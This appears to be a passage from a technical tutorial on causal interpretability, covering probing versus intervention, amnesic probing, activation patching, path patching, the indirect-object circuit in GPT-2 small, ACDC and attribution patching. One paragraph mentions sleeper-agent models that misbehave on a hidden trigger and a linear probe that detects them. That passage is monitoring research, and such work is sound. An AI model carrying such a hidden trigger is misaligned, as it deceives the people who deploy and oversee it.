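The example network has A = x, D = x, C = ReLU(2A − 1) and Y = A + C. If x is equally likely to be 0 or 2, Y is equally likely to be 0 or 5, so its average is 2.5.

D is 0 only when x is 0, so E[Y | D = 0] = 0. A probe on D would predict Y perfectly, but only because D and Y both depend on x. Setting D to 0 never changes Y, so E[Y | do(D = 0)] is 2.5, the average of Y without the intervention.

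A and D are equal in every ordinary run, so we can't distinguish them using the recorded values alone. We can distinguish them by intervening, since do(A = 0) makes Y equal to 0 in every run. For A, conditioning and intervening give the same answer, because x affects Y only through A.

For the edge A→Y, observing a 0 and setting the edge to 0 give different answers. In the ordinary runs where this edge carries 0, A = 0 and Y is always 0. If we instead set the edge to 0 in every run, Y is still 0 when x = 0, but it is 3 when x = 2, as in the previous section, so the average of Y is 1.5.

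| Variable or edge | Average Y in runs where its value is 0 | Average Y when we set it to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| D | 0 | 2.5 |
| A | 0 | 0 |
| A→Y | 0 | 1.5 |
| A→C | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 1 |

The figure of 1.5 depends on a run in which Y receives 0 from A and 3 from C. Ordinary runs never contain this combination, because A sends the same value along both of its edges. Recording more runs doesn't help, because each would repeat one of the same two.

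We cannot predict the missing case by fitting a formula of the form Y = aA + bC to the recordings, because they do not determine the constants a and b. The runs with x = 0 do not constrain the constants, and the runs with x = 2 show only that 2a + 3b = 5. The true values, a = b = 1, satisfy this equation, but so do a = 2.5, b = 0 and a = 0, b = 5/3. For a run with A→Y at 0 and C at 3, these three formulas predict that Y will be 3, 0 and 5, respectively.

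More varied inputs would help only if we assume that Y is a weighted sum of A and C. If x could also be 1, those runs would have A = 1, C = 1 and Y = 2, so a + b = 2. Together with the first equation, this gives a = b = 1. Without the assumption, the formula Y = A + ReLU(2A − 1) also matches every possible recording, and in that formula Y doesn't depend on C. To rule out this formula, we need to look at the network's equations or intervene.

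### Amnesic probing

If a model uses a property, removing that property from its activations should make it perform worse. Elazar and colleagues call a test based on this idea amnesic probing. For a linear probe with direction w, one removes the property by replacing h with

h̃ = h − (h·w / |w|²) w

This subtracts the part of h that lies along w, so the probe gives every input the same score. The model then continues from h̃, so this is an intervention, do(h = h̃).

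Removing a probe's direction from an activation can distinguish between probes that are equally accurate. Suppose we record A and D from the example network as a vector (A, D), which is (2, 2) on the clean input and (0, 0) on the corrupted one. Linear probes with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) both predict Y perfectly. Removing the direction (1, 0) from the clean vector leaves (0, 2), and Y falls from 5 to 0, while removing (0, 1) leaves (2, 0), and Y stays at 5.

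Removing one direction from a real model's activations usually leaves other directions that also predict the property. Elazar and colleagues therefore used iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which trains a probe, removes the directions it uses, and repeats on what remains until a new probe does no better than guessing the most common label. They applied this to the last layer of BERT, just before it predicts words. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

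| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal (%) | Directions removed | Word prediction after removal (%) | Word prediction after random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntactic dependency | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entity | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
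| End of phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

BERT predicted words with about 94% accuracy before any removal. Probes found the start and end of phrases far more accurately than chance, but removing this information didn't reduce word prediction accuracy. Removing information about broad parts of speech lowered accuracy by 32 points, while removing random directions lowered it by less than 5. Elazar and colleagues found no correlation across the six properties between probe accuracy and importance for word prediction. Six properties are too few to rule out a moderate correlation, and the number of directions removed also varied greatly. The contrasts between individual properties are therefore better evidence.

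The phrase-boundary result applies only to the last step of the computation, since earlier layers may already have used the information. It also depends on whether BERT can see the word it has to predict, as it could in the experiment above. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, as in BERT's training, removing phrase-boundary information lowered accuracy by 0.8 points for phrase starts and 1.5 points for phrase ends, a little more than removing random directions did.

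INLP can also remove too much. For syntactic dependency, it removed 738 directions from BERT's 768-dimensional activation vectors, and removing that many random directions also ruined word prediction. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment for three of the properties and found that INLP did less damage than random removal for two of them. These results were therefore no evidence that BERT used those two properties.

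They then tried two more precise methods. Mean projection removes one direction per label, the difference between that label's average activation and the average of the rest. LEACE, a related method, provably removes all linear information about the property. For syntactic dependency, both methods removed 41 directions, compared with 779 for INLP. Word prediction accuracy fell from 94.1% to 79.5% with mean projection and to 86.8% with LEACE, while removing random directions left it near 94%. BERT does seem to use syntactic dependency to predict words, but the loss is 7 to 15 points instead of the 87 that Elazar and colleagues measured.

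*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) requires this kind of intervention to be complete, meaning that it fully removes or changes the target property, and selective, meaning that it affects other properties as little as possible. INLP's random control showed a failure of selectivity.

Even a perfectly selective removal can fail to reveal that the model uses some information, because the model may have a second copy of it. If the example network computed Y = max(A, D) + C, setting D to 0 on the clean input would leave Y at 5, because A would still be 2. Setting only the edge A→Y to 0 would also leave Y at 5, but setting both to 0 would lower it to 3. For this reason, Barez and colleagues caution that unchanged performance after a removal doesn't show that the model didn't use the information.

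### A vision transformer that counts

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, used probes and activation patching on the same activations. They trained a 12-layer vision transformer to count the black shapes in images containing 1 to 10 of them, and it reached 100% accuracy. A vision transformer divides an image into square patches and treats each patch as a token. An extra token, called CLS, collects information from the patches, and the classifier uses it to predict the count.

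For the probes, Huang and Chang generated 100 images per count and trained linear classifiers to predict the total from a single token's activation. For activation patching, they used pairs of images that differed in the number of objects. In their main example, the clean image contains objects A and B, and the corrupted image contains only A. They copied one token's activation from one run to the other, one layer at a time, and measured the logit for "two" minus the logit for "one".

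Although object A appears in both images, copying its middle-layer activation from one image to the other changed the predicted count from one to two, or from two to one in the opposite direction. So the activation at A's position must have contained some information about the rest of the image. But probes on object tokens in these layers recovered the count poorly. In the final layers, probes on object tokens were more than 90% accurate, but copying the activations no longer changed the prediction.

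The CLS token showed a similar mismatch. Probes recovered the count from its activation with more than 90% accuracy by the middle layers, but patching that activation changed the prediction only in the final layers.

The network's graph explains part of this. The classifier reads only CLS after the last layer, so the object tokens there have no outgoing edges, like D in the example network. Huang and Chang suggest, as a preliminary explanation for the CLS result, that later layers keep adding information from the patches to CLS, which could override a value copied in earlier.

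The probes might partly explain the poor accuracy in the middle layers. They were linear and were trained on only about 750 images, with activation vectors of 768 entries. Still, probes of the same kind, trained on the same amount of data, did well on object tokens in later layers. Further patching experiments suggest the middle-layer information is incomplete. When Huang and Chang copied one object's activation from an image with three objects into an image with one, the predicted count rose to two at some layers but never to three. They report that the general pattern held across 20 pairs of images.

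### Ablating what a probe uses

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe that distinguishes true statements from false ones in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a language model from Google. They instructed the model to answer "True" or "False" incorrectly, and the probe had an AUROC of 0.98 on the resulting activations. To find out which parts of the probe mattered, they used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that approximated each activation vector as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a set of 16,384.

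Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features by how closely each one aligned with the probe's direction, and separately by how sensitive the model's answer was to it, as measured by gradients. The top 100 features in the two rankings had only 12 in common, though chance would give fewer than one. They then removed sets of 16 features and counted how often the model's answer changed.

| Features removed | Answers changed (%) | Relative shift in the probe's score |
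|---|---|---|
| High in both rankings | 12.1 | 0.05 |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1 | 0.16 |
| Highest gradient sensitivity | 5.4 | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8 | 0.002 |

The features most aligned with the probe had a larger effect on the probe's score than the features that ranked high in both lists, but only half the effect on the model's answers. Tiwari and colleagues also selected 16 features by combining alignment with how active each feature was, and removing these changed 17.6% of answers. Alignment alone predicted the effect on answers poorly, partly because a feature can point in the probe's direction but rarely be active.

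Removing the probe's entire direction changed 18.1% of the answers, so the direction as a whole does affect behaviour, though the paper's title could suggest otherwise. We can't tell from the probe's weights alone which features are responsible. The evidence comes mainly from one layer of one model, and the advantage of the shared features shrank when Tiwari and colleagues ranked features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half. In this stricter test, removing the shared features changed 12.2% of answers, compared with 8.5% for features that ranked high only for the probe.

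Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, studied a small network that solves puzzles by repeatedly updating two internal states. On Sudoku, linear probes predicted with about 88% accuracy whether a cell broke the row, column or box rule. Removing the probes' directions barely changed the network's solutions, and removing random directions had about the same effect. But zeroing one entire state at every step lowered the share of correct cells by 19.3 percentage points. The states have 512 dimensions, so the same information may well be available in directions that the probes didn't use.

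Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, explain why the best direction for detecting a property may not be the best one for changing it. Suppose one activation equals s + n and another equals n, where s is a property that is either 0 or 1 and n is unrelated variation. Subtracting the second activation from the first gives exactly s, so the ideal probe has direction (1, −1). But when s goes from 0 to 1, the activations change by (1, 0) on average. The probe uses the second activation only to cancel n, so adding the probe's direction to the activations would also change n for every later node that uses it.

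Sadeghi and Becker tested this in three language models, for truthfulness and sentiment, by adding different directions to the activations at strengths that had equal side effects on unrelated text. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and property, the best directions for changing the output were closer to the average difference than the best probe was. The gap varies by behaviour. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) reports an angle near 0° between the best directions for detecting and controlling output format, and about 83° for hallucination.

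### What observation is good for

Observation takes much less compute than intervention. Researchers can record every activation for a prompt in one forward pass and use the same recordings to train probes for many properties. Patching every edge in the two-layer toy transformer from the first section would take 26 more passes per prompt pair, and large models have far more edges.

Barez and colleagues consider probes most productive as a source of hypotheses to test with interventions. Othello-GPT, a transformer that predicts moves in the board game Othello, illustrates this. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) reports that Li and colleagues first found that nonlinear probes could reconstruct the board position from the network's activations with few errors. They then changed the activations to represent a different position, and the predicted moves shifted towards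 those legal in that position. Without the probes, they would have had little idea how to change the activations to represent a different position.

For some purposes, such as monitoring, a correlation is enough. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment on "sleeper agents", language models that behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt. A simple linear probe detected when a model was about to misbehave, with an AUROC above 99%. A monitor like this doesn't need to use the same information as the model, but its accuracy could fall if the correlation changes in deployment.

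Probes can also help locate a failure. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) describes trials in which a language model chose the wrong answer from about 50 candidates. In one setting, a linear probe on the final layer recovered the right answer in 73.9% of these trials, compared with about 2% for guessing. So the final layer usually still contained information about the right answer, even though the model's output was wrong.

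Intervening on an activation can show that it affects the output, but not what information it contains. In the counting transformer, patching showed that an object's activation in the middle layers affects the predicted count. As Huang and Chang note, the activation could have this effect because it contains the count or because it contains an intermediate signal that later layers use to compute the count. The probes had low accuracy in those layers, which favours the second explanation.

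## Experiments that overwrite activations

To measure the effect of an edge, a researcher runs the model on a clean and a corrupted prompt, stores the activations, and reruns one prompt with the edge's value taken from the other. She repeats this for many prompt pairs and averages the changes in L, then does the same for each edge she wants to compare. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) recommends starting with larger units, such as the whole residual stream at one layer and position, then moving to single components and finally edges. Patching nodes may show that both A and B matter without showing how they are connected. A might affect the output only through B, or directly, with B amplifying or dampening A's signal. Patching the edge from A to the output distinguishes these cases.

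### Choosing the replacement value

The replacement value e can come from another prompt, but researchers have also used zeros, averages and random noise. These choices can give different results for the same edge.

Zero ablation sets e to 0. Suppose the example network had an extra node B that equals 4 on every input, and the output were Y = A + C + B. B contains no information about the input, so replacing it with its value from any other prompt would change nothing. Setting B to 0, however, would lower Y by 4 and make B seem important. Later components in a real network may rely on a constant like this. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) suggest in *Interpretability in the Wild* that this may be one reason zero ablation gave them noisy results.

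Mean ablation sets e to its average value over a set of prompts. This removes information that varies across the set and keeps whatever is constant. If x is equally likely to be 0 or 2, the average of A is 1. Setting A→C to 1 on the clean input gives C = 1 and Y = 3, a change of −2, whereas the corrupted value gave −3. The result also depends on which prompts are averaged. Wang and colleagues studied sentences in which one name always occurs twice. An average over those sentences would still contain the information that a name is repeated, so they averaged over sentences with three different names.

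A third method adds random noise to the input. Meng, Bau and colleagues used it in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) to study how GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, recalls facts. They added noise to the token vectors of a subject, such as the name of a landmark, so that the model no longer gave the right answer. They then restored clean activations one place at a time to see which ones brought the answer back. Restoring MLP outputs in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject, had a particularly strong effect. They called the method causal tracing. Adding noise produces a corrupted run without a second prompt, but the result depends on the amount of noise. Heimersheim and Nanda cite later work in which the model could still give the right answer under slightly weaker noise.

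When researchers overwrite an activation with its value from another prompt, they can choose which information changes. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest several alternatives to the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Values from "The Louvre is in" change the landmark but keep the language and the type of question. Values from an Italian translation change the language but keep the landmark. Researchers can also compare "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "The Colosseum is in the country of" to find what determines whether the model recalls a city or a country.

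| Replacement value | What a change in L shows |
|---|---|
| Zero | The behaviour depends on the component's output, including any constant part |
| Average over a set of prompts | It depends on something that varies across the set |
| Value from a run with added noise | It depends on something that the noise destroyed |
| Value from a matched prompt | It depends on something that differs between the two prompts |

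*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) compares noise with matched prompts in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads. The prompts have the form "The organization estimates that 40-", with numbers from 0 to 100, and the model usually completes the range with a larger number. The experiment replaces the output of one head at a time with that head's output from a run with either noise added to the number or a different number.

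| Heads replaced | Probability that a number comes next, values from noise (%) | Probability that a number comes next, values from another number (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.1 | 88.1 |
| Head 5.6 | 82.5 | 88.0 |
| Head 6.1 | 83.9 | 88.3 |
| All heads | 26.9 | 88.1 |

Head 5.6 is head 6 in layer 5, counting both from zero. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues speculate that these two heads help the model recognise that the token before the hyphen is a number. Noise destroys that information, while substituting a different number preserves it. Matched prompts are therefore better for studying how the model chooses the second number, because they leave these heads out. The matched values are also closer to what the network normally computes.

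### Corrupting a clean run and restoring a corrupted one

Most of the experiments in the earlier sections put corrupted values into a clean run, which researchers call noising. Denoising does the reverse, putting clean values into a corrupted run. Noising tests whether an activation is necessary for the behaviour when everything else is intact, while denoising tests whether restoring the activation is sufficient to bring the behaviour back.

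To report denoising results, researchers often use the normalised recovery score:

recovery = (L_patched − L_corrupted) / (L_clean − L_corrupted)

The score is 0 if the patch makes no difference and 1 if it restores the clean value of L. For noising, the corresponding score is the share of the behaviour lost, (L_clean − L_patched) / (L_clean − L_corrupted).

In the example network, L is 5 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one. Restoring A→Y in the corrupted run gives Y = 2 + 0 = 2, a recovery of 0.4. Corrupting the same edge in the clean run lowers Y from 5 to 3, a loss of 0.4. The two agree because Y adds its inputs. They disagree if we change the output equation:

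| Output equation | Share lost when A→Y is corrupted | Share recovered when A→Y is restored |
|---|---|---|
| Y = A + C | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Y = A × C | 1 | 0 |
| Y = max(A, D) | 0 | 1 |

A maximum needs only one of its inputs intact, unlike the product we saw with direct and indirect effects, which needs both. Corrupting A→Y therefore has no effect on the maximum, because D still supplies a 2, and restoring A→Y recovers the full clean output. Heimersheim and Nanda describe the same pattern with logic gates. Noising detects both inputs to an AND gate and misses both inputs to an OR gate, while denoising does the opposite.

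Denoising a node late in the network can restore the behaviour even if earlier nodes are also essential. Heimersheim and Nanda give the invented example of a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words and raises the logit of "Prize". Corrupting either the head or the neuron breaks the behaviour. Restoring the neuron alone is enough to fix it, because the neuron's stored value was computed with the head's clean output, but restoring the head alone is not, because the neuron would still receive the wrong word at the second position. A successful denoising experiment therefore finds a point or set of points through which all the relevant information passes, but it may miss other essential nodes.

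The recovery score can also mislead when L is a logit difference. Suppose L is 4 on the clean prompt and −4 on the corrupted one. A patch that damages the model so badly that both answers get the same logit would give L = 0, a recovery of 0.5, so Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the individual logits or log probabilities as well. They still prefer the logit difference to probability for most purposes, because components add to the logits, and adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

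### Gender bias in GPT-2

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) were among the first to apply this approach to language models, in a study of gender bias titled *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*. They gave GPT-2 models prompts such as "The nurse said that" and divided the probability of "he" by the probability of "she". In their worked example, this ratio rose from about 0.14 to about 13.1 when they changed "nurse" to "man", which they write as a do-operation on the prompt. They define the total effect as the proportional change, which is about 93 here.

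To measure how much of this effect passes through a particular neuron, they kept the word "nurse" and set the neuron to the value it takes when the word is "man". This is activation patching, and they call the resulting change the neuron's indirect effect. The change of word is the cause and the neuron is the mediator, so "indirect" refers to the route from the prompt through the neuron, regardless of how many later components the neuron's output passes through.

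Vig et al. (2020) studied attention heads using sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". They compared the probabilities the model gave to two continuations, "was caring" and "was screaming". Under the gender stereotype, "she" refers to the nurse, which fits the first continuation, while the second fits the farmer. They then ran the model with "he" in place of "she" and copied the attention weights of individual heads into the run on the original sentence. In GPT-2 small, copying the weights of 10 heads had as large an effect as copying those of all 144. They chose the 10 heads by greedy search, and the first six were all in layers 4 and 5.

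This is evidence that a few heads have most of the effect, but it doesn't show that the other 134 do nothing. Vig and colleagues found that many heads reduce the effect, so ten heads that increase it can match the full set partly because those other heads lower the full set's total.

In GPT-2 small, the effects of patching each neuron separately summed to 4.0, but patching all of them together had an effect of 112.3. Vig and colleagues conclude that neurons act synergistically, but part of the gap could arise because they measure an effect as the proportional change in a ratio. Suppose two neurons each multiply the ratio of "he" to "she" by 10. Each has an effect of 9 on its own, for a total of 18, but together they multiply the ratio by 100, an effect of 99. If the effect were measured as a change in logit difference, each neuron would add 2.3 and the two together would add 4.6, which shows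 no interaction.

### Tracing a circuit through its edges

Wang and colleagues patched edges, rather than nodes as Vig and colleagues did, to work out how GPT-2 small completes a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, so L is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Across 100,000 sentences with various names, places and objects, L averaged 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time. They made each corrupted prompt by replacing the names with three unrelated ones, which keeps the grammar but removes the information needed for the task.

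They introduced path patching for this study. It resembles the two-run procedure for edge effects described earlier, but it holds only the other heads fixed and recomputes the MLP layers. Each result therefore includes the effect of routes from the sender to the receiver through MLPs, as well as the effect of the direct edge. In the example network, where C acts like an MLP layer, the result for A and Y would be −5 instead of −2.

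Wang and colleagues began at the output and worked backwards. They patched the connection from each head to the final logits, averaging over more than 200 prompt pairs. Only a few heads had a large effect. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 lowered L sharply. These heads attend mostly to "Mary" and copy it to the output, so the team called them name movers. They then looked for the earlier heads that cause the name movers to attend to "Mary", and repeated the process from there.

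| Receiver | Heads found | What they appear to do |
|---|---|---|
| Final logits | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Copy "Mary" to the output |
| Queries of the name movers | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Values of those four heads | 0.1, 3.0, 5.5, 6.9 | Signal that "John" is repeated, and where it first occurred |
| Keys of heads 5.5 and 6.9 | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about each token to the next position |

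Heads 5.5 and 6.9 are induction heads. If a text contains A followed by B, and A appears again, an induction head usually attends to B and raises its logit. Here, other heads use the output of 5.5 and 6.9 to locate the earlier "John". The search also found two heads, 10.7 and 11.10, that lower L by reducing the logit of the name they attend to.

Node patching would have shown that many of these heads matter, but the edges also show the order in which the heads pass on information and which input of the receiving head they affect. For example, heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 influence the answer by changing the name movers' queries, which changes where the name movers attend.

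Wang and colleagues then used several kinds of corrupted prompt to find out what those four heads communicate. They might identify the repeated name (a token signal) or its earlier position (a position signal). Swapping the first two names, to give "John and Mary went to the store, John gave", reverses the position signal and keeps the token signal. Random names in the original pattern keep the position signal and remove the token signal. Wang and colleagues overwrote the outputs of all four heads with values from prompts like these, and measured L for the original names:

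| Token signal | L with the original position signal | L with the position signal reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Reversed | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Reversing the position signal alone gives "John" the higher probability, while reversing the token signal only halves L. The six results fit the formula L = 2.31P + 0.99T fairly well, with an average error of 7% of the original L. P is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the reversed one, and T is 1 for the original token signal, 0 for a random one and −1 for the reversed one. The heads therefore convey both kinds of information, and position affects L more than twice as much as the token does.

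### Testing the whole circuit

The final circuit has 26 heads, including eight that take over from the name movers when those are removed. To test it, Wang and colleagues replaced every head outside the circuit, at every token position, with its average over sentences with three names. L fell by 0.46, so the circuit keeps 87% of the original 3.56. They call this test faithfulness. All the MLP layers stayed in place, so the result doesn't show that the 26 heads could do the task without them. The model failed when they removed every MLP after the first layer.

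A smaller circuit, without the eight substitutes and the two heads that lower L, scored even better on this test, with a gap of 0.1. Leaving out components that work against the behaviour can compensate for leaving out components that support it. We therefore can't tell from faithfulness alone which circuit is more complete.

Wang and colleagues used a second test, completeness, to check whether the circuit was missing any parts. They removed the same set of heads from the circuit and from the full model, and compared the two values of L. If the circuit contains everything relevant, the values should stay close whichever heads are removed. They did stay close when the researchers removed random sets or whole groups of heads with the same function. But when they searched for the worst sets, they found differences of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original L. So although the circuit describes the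 model's usual behaviour well, it predicts the effects of certain interventions poorly.

The circuit helped Wang and colleagues predict a failure on ordinary text. Since the model finds the answer by detecting the repeated name, a second mention of "Mary" should cause errors. They added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the sentence that introduces both names and the one in which John gives something away. The model preferred "John" 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.7% for the original sentences. When the added sentence mentioned "John" instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the extra length wasn't the cause. They acknowledge that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit.

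Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues extended path patching so that a researcher can test a claim about any set of paths from the input to the output. The claim is that only those paths matter, so corrupting all the others should leave the output unchanged. To do this, they give each path its own copy of the input. The example network has two paths that reach the output, so we can write

Y(x1, x2) = x1 + ReLU(2 × x2 − 1)

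where x1 is the copy for x→A→Y and x2 is the copy for x→A→C→Y. Suppose we claim that only the path through C matters. We set x1 to its corrupted value of 0 and leave x2 at 2, so Y = 3. The claim leaves 2 of the total effect of 5 unexplained.

The proportion explained, calculated over many pairs of inputs, is 1 minus the ratio of the average absolute unexplained effect to the average total effect. It is 60% for our claim. Wang and colleagues' faithfulness test instead compares two averages, so errors in opposite directions can cancel.

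Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used this measure to test the standard account of induction heads in a small transformer with two attention layers and no MLPs. In the simplest version of that account, a head in the first layer copies the identity of each token to the position after it. An induction head in the second layer then attends to the position where this copied identity matches the current token, and copies the token at that position. The paths in this version explained only 28.2% of the induction heads' effect on the model's loss.

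They then added paths in stages. First-layer heads also pass on information about the token at their own position, and including those paths raised the figure to 48.6%. Allowing the heads to match several recent tokens instead of one raised it to 55.2%. Next, they looked for individual words on which the reduced network did worse than the original, and many were names that had already appeared in the text. One of the induction heads also seemed to make certain tokens more likely simply because they had occurred before. Adding the paths for this raised the figure to 73.5%.

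A high proportion explained doesn't show that the other paths are unused. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues imagine a network whose output is the majority vote of several identical components. Any majority of them determines the output, so a claim that includes only a bare majority would score 100%.

### Removing edges one at a time

Choosing which edges to test took Wang and colleagues a lot of manual work. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues automated the search in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). Their algorithm, ACDC, starts with the complete graph and a threshold:

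1. Begin at the output and take the nodes in reverse order, from last to first.
2. For each node, set one of its incoming edges to its corrupted value.
3. Measure how much further this moves the output from that of the original model.
4. If the increase is below the threshold, leave the edge corrupted from then on. Otherwise, restore it.
5. Continue until every edge has had a test. The edges that are still clean form the circuit.

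The usual measure in step 3 is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the model's probabilities for all possible next tokens before and after the change. Unlike a logit difference, it penalizes any departure from the original output, including an improvement on the task. This makes it harder to get a good score by dropping components that work against the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda note a drawback: it also picks up changes unrelated to the task.

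We can apply ACDC to the example network, using the change in Y as the measure. With a threshold of 1, ACDC keeps A→Y (a change of 2), C→Y (3), A→C (3) and x→A (5). It removes x→D because removing it doesn't change Y. With a threshold of 2.5, it also removes A→Y, leaving only the path x→A→C→Y.

The order in which ACDC tests edges can affect which ones it keeps. Suppose the output is Y = max(A, D), and the threshold is again 1. If ACDC tests A→Y first, corrupting that edge leaves Y unchanged because D still supplies a 2, so the algorithm removes the edge. When it then corrupts D→Y, Y falls to 0, so it keeps that edge. Testing the edges in the opposite order would keep A→Y and remove D→Y. Either resulting circuit reproduces the clean output but includes only one of the two edges that could have produced it.

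ACDC needs at least one run per edge. The gradient methods in the next section, which Syed and colleagues compared with ACDC, are mainly meant to reduce the number of runs. Exact patching is still feasible in large models if researchers test fewer connections. In Chinchilla, for example, Lieberum and colleagues measured total effects and direct effects on the output, so the number of measurements grew only with the number of nodes.

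### Averages and confidence intervals

Every effect in these experiments is an average over the prompts and interventions that the researcher chose. Asiaee makes this explicit by writing the result as

θ = E[score(x, i)], with x drawn from D and i drawn from Π

where D is the distribution of inputs and Π is the distribution of interventions. If a researcher always patches the same edge with values from matched prompts, Π contains only that kind of intervention. Changing either distribution changes the quantity being measured, even if the network and the score stay the same.

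Asiaee took a network that classifies handwritten digits and reduced one of its layers from 512 units to 256 by removing the units whose activations varied least. He then swapped activations between images, making the same swaps in the original and reduced networks. The two networks' predictions agreed in 99.0% of cases when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but in only 68.9% when the chance was 50%. A claim that the reduced network is "99% faithful" therefore can't be interpreted without the swap rate.

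The average also has sampling error, since researchers test a limited number of prompts. For scores between 0 and 1, a standard bound gives a 95% confidence interval of

average ± √(ln(40) / 2n)

after n tests. With 2,000 tests, the margin is about 0.03. This is valid only if the researcher fixes n in advance. In practice, people often look at the results as they arrive and stop when the evidence seems strong enough, which gives chance more opportunities to mislead them.

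Certified Interventional Fidelity (Asiaee, 2026) uses confidence sequences, which remain valid no matter how often the researcher checks the results or when she stops testing. The simplest version divides the 5% risk of error among all possible stopping points, which widens the margin of error after 2,000 tests from 0.03 to about 0.07.

A second version is based on betting. For each possible value m of the true average, a hypothetical gambler starts with one dollar and bets against m on every new score, at odds that would be fair if m were correct. If m is correct, the chance that the gambler ever reaches 20 dollars is at most 5%, so we can reject every m for which the gambler reaches that sum. When the scores vary little, gamblers betting against wrong values reach 20 dollars sooner, so the interval shrinks faster.

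Asiaee applied both versions to Wang and colleagues' task in GPT-2 small. He restored the clean activations of 3 to 13 heads in corrupted runs and computed the recovery score, clipped to the range 0 to 1. After 2,000 tests, the betting intervals had a margin of about 0.005, compared with 0.07 for the simpler version.

| Heads restored | Average recovery | Tests needed to establish at least 0.90 | Tests needed to establish at least 0.95 |
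|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.964 | 110 | 840 |
| 7 | 0.959 | 118 | 1,545 |
| 9 | 0.970 | 104 | 413 |
| 11 | 0.971 | 104 | 369 |
| 13 | 0.972 | 102 | 357 |

The test counts are for the betting version. The simpler version needed almost 2,000 tests to establish a recovery of 0.90 for the three largest sets, and it couldn't establish 0.95 for any set with that many tests.

The three heads in the set are name movers, and restoring them recovers about 96% of the behaviour. Yet when Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers from clean runs, L fell by only 5%, because other heads compensated. The two studies used different replacement values, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, this is the pattern we saw with Y = max(A, D), where restoring one input is sufficient but neither is necessary.

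Clipping the scores to between 0 and 1 makes the intervals possible, but it can hide harmful effects. If restoring a head gives a recovery of 0.5 on half of the prompts and −0.5 on the other half, its average effect is 0. Clipping the negative scores to 0 raises the average to 0.25.

The intervals are also valid only if the researcher chose the component before seeing the data. Someone who tests all 144 heads in GPT-2 small and reports the best one will tend to overstate its effect, because chance probably inflated the estimate. Asiaee's simplest remedy is to divide the permitted risk of error by the number of candidates. With 144 heads, each interval would then need a confidence level of about 99.97% instead of 95%.

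## Gradient estimates of edge interventions

Patching takes one forward pass per edge for each prompt pair. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) reports that GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, so patching all of them on 1,000 prompt pairs would take more than 32 million passes. Finer nodes and larger models increase the number of passes. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion nodes in Chinchilla on a prompt of 1,024 tokens if every neuron at every position is a node.

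Researchers therefore often estimate the effects from gradients, which measure how fast L changes as a value inside the network changes. This method, called attribution patching, takes two forward passes and one backward pass per prompt pair, no matter how many edges the network has.

### The first-order estimate

Let f(e) = L(x_clean | do(E = e)). This is the metric as a function of the value we put on edge E. The exact effect is f(e_corr) − f(e_clean). To estimate it, we take the slope of f at e_clean and assume that f is a straight line from there to e_corr:

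L(x_clean | do(E = e_corr)) − L(x_clean) ≈ (e_corr − e_clean) · ∂L/∂e

Syed and colleagues write the last factor in full as the derivative of L(x_clean | do(E = e_clean)) with respect to e_clean. The do-expression makes the edge's value a variable, which is necessary because L(x_clean) is a fixed number for a given prompt, even though setting an edge to the value it already has changes nothing. It also specifies that the sender's other receivers keep their usual input. In the example network, the derivative of Y with respect to the node A is 3 on the clean input, because each extra unit of A adds 1 directly and 2 through C. The derivative with respect to the edge A→C is 2, because only the input to C changes.

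In a transformer, the estimate is the dot product of two vectors, e_corr − e_clean and the gradient. If the sender's output changes from (2, 1) to (0, 1) and the gradient is (0.5, 3), the estimate is −2 × 0.5 + 0 × 3 = −1.

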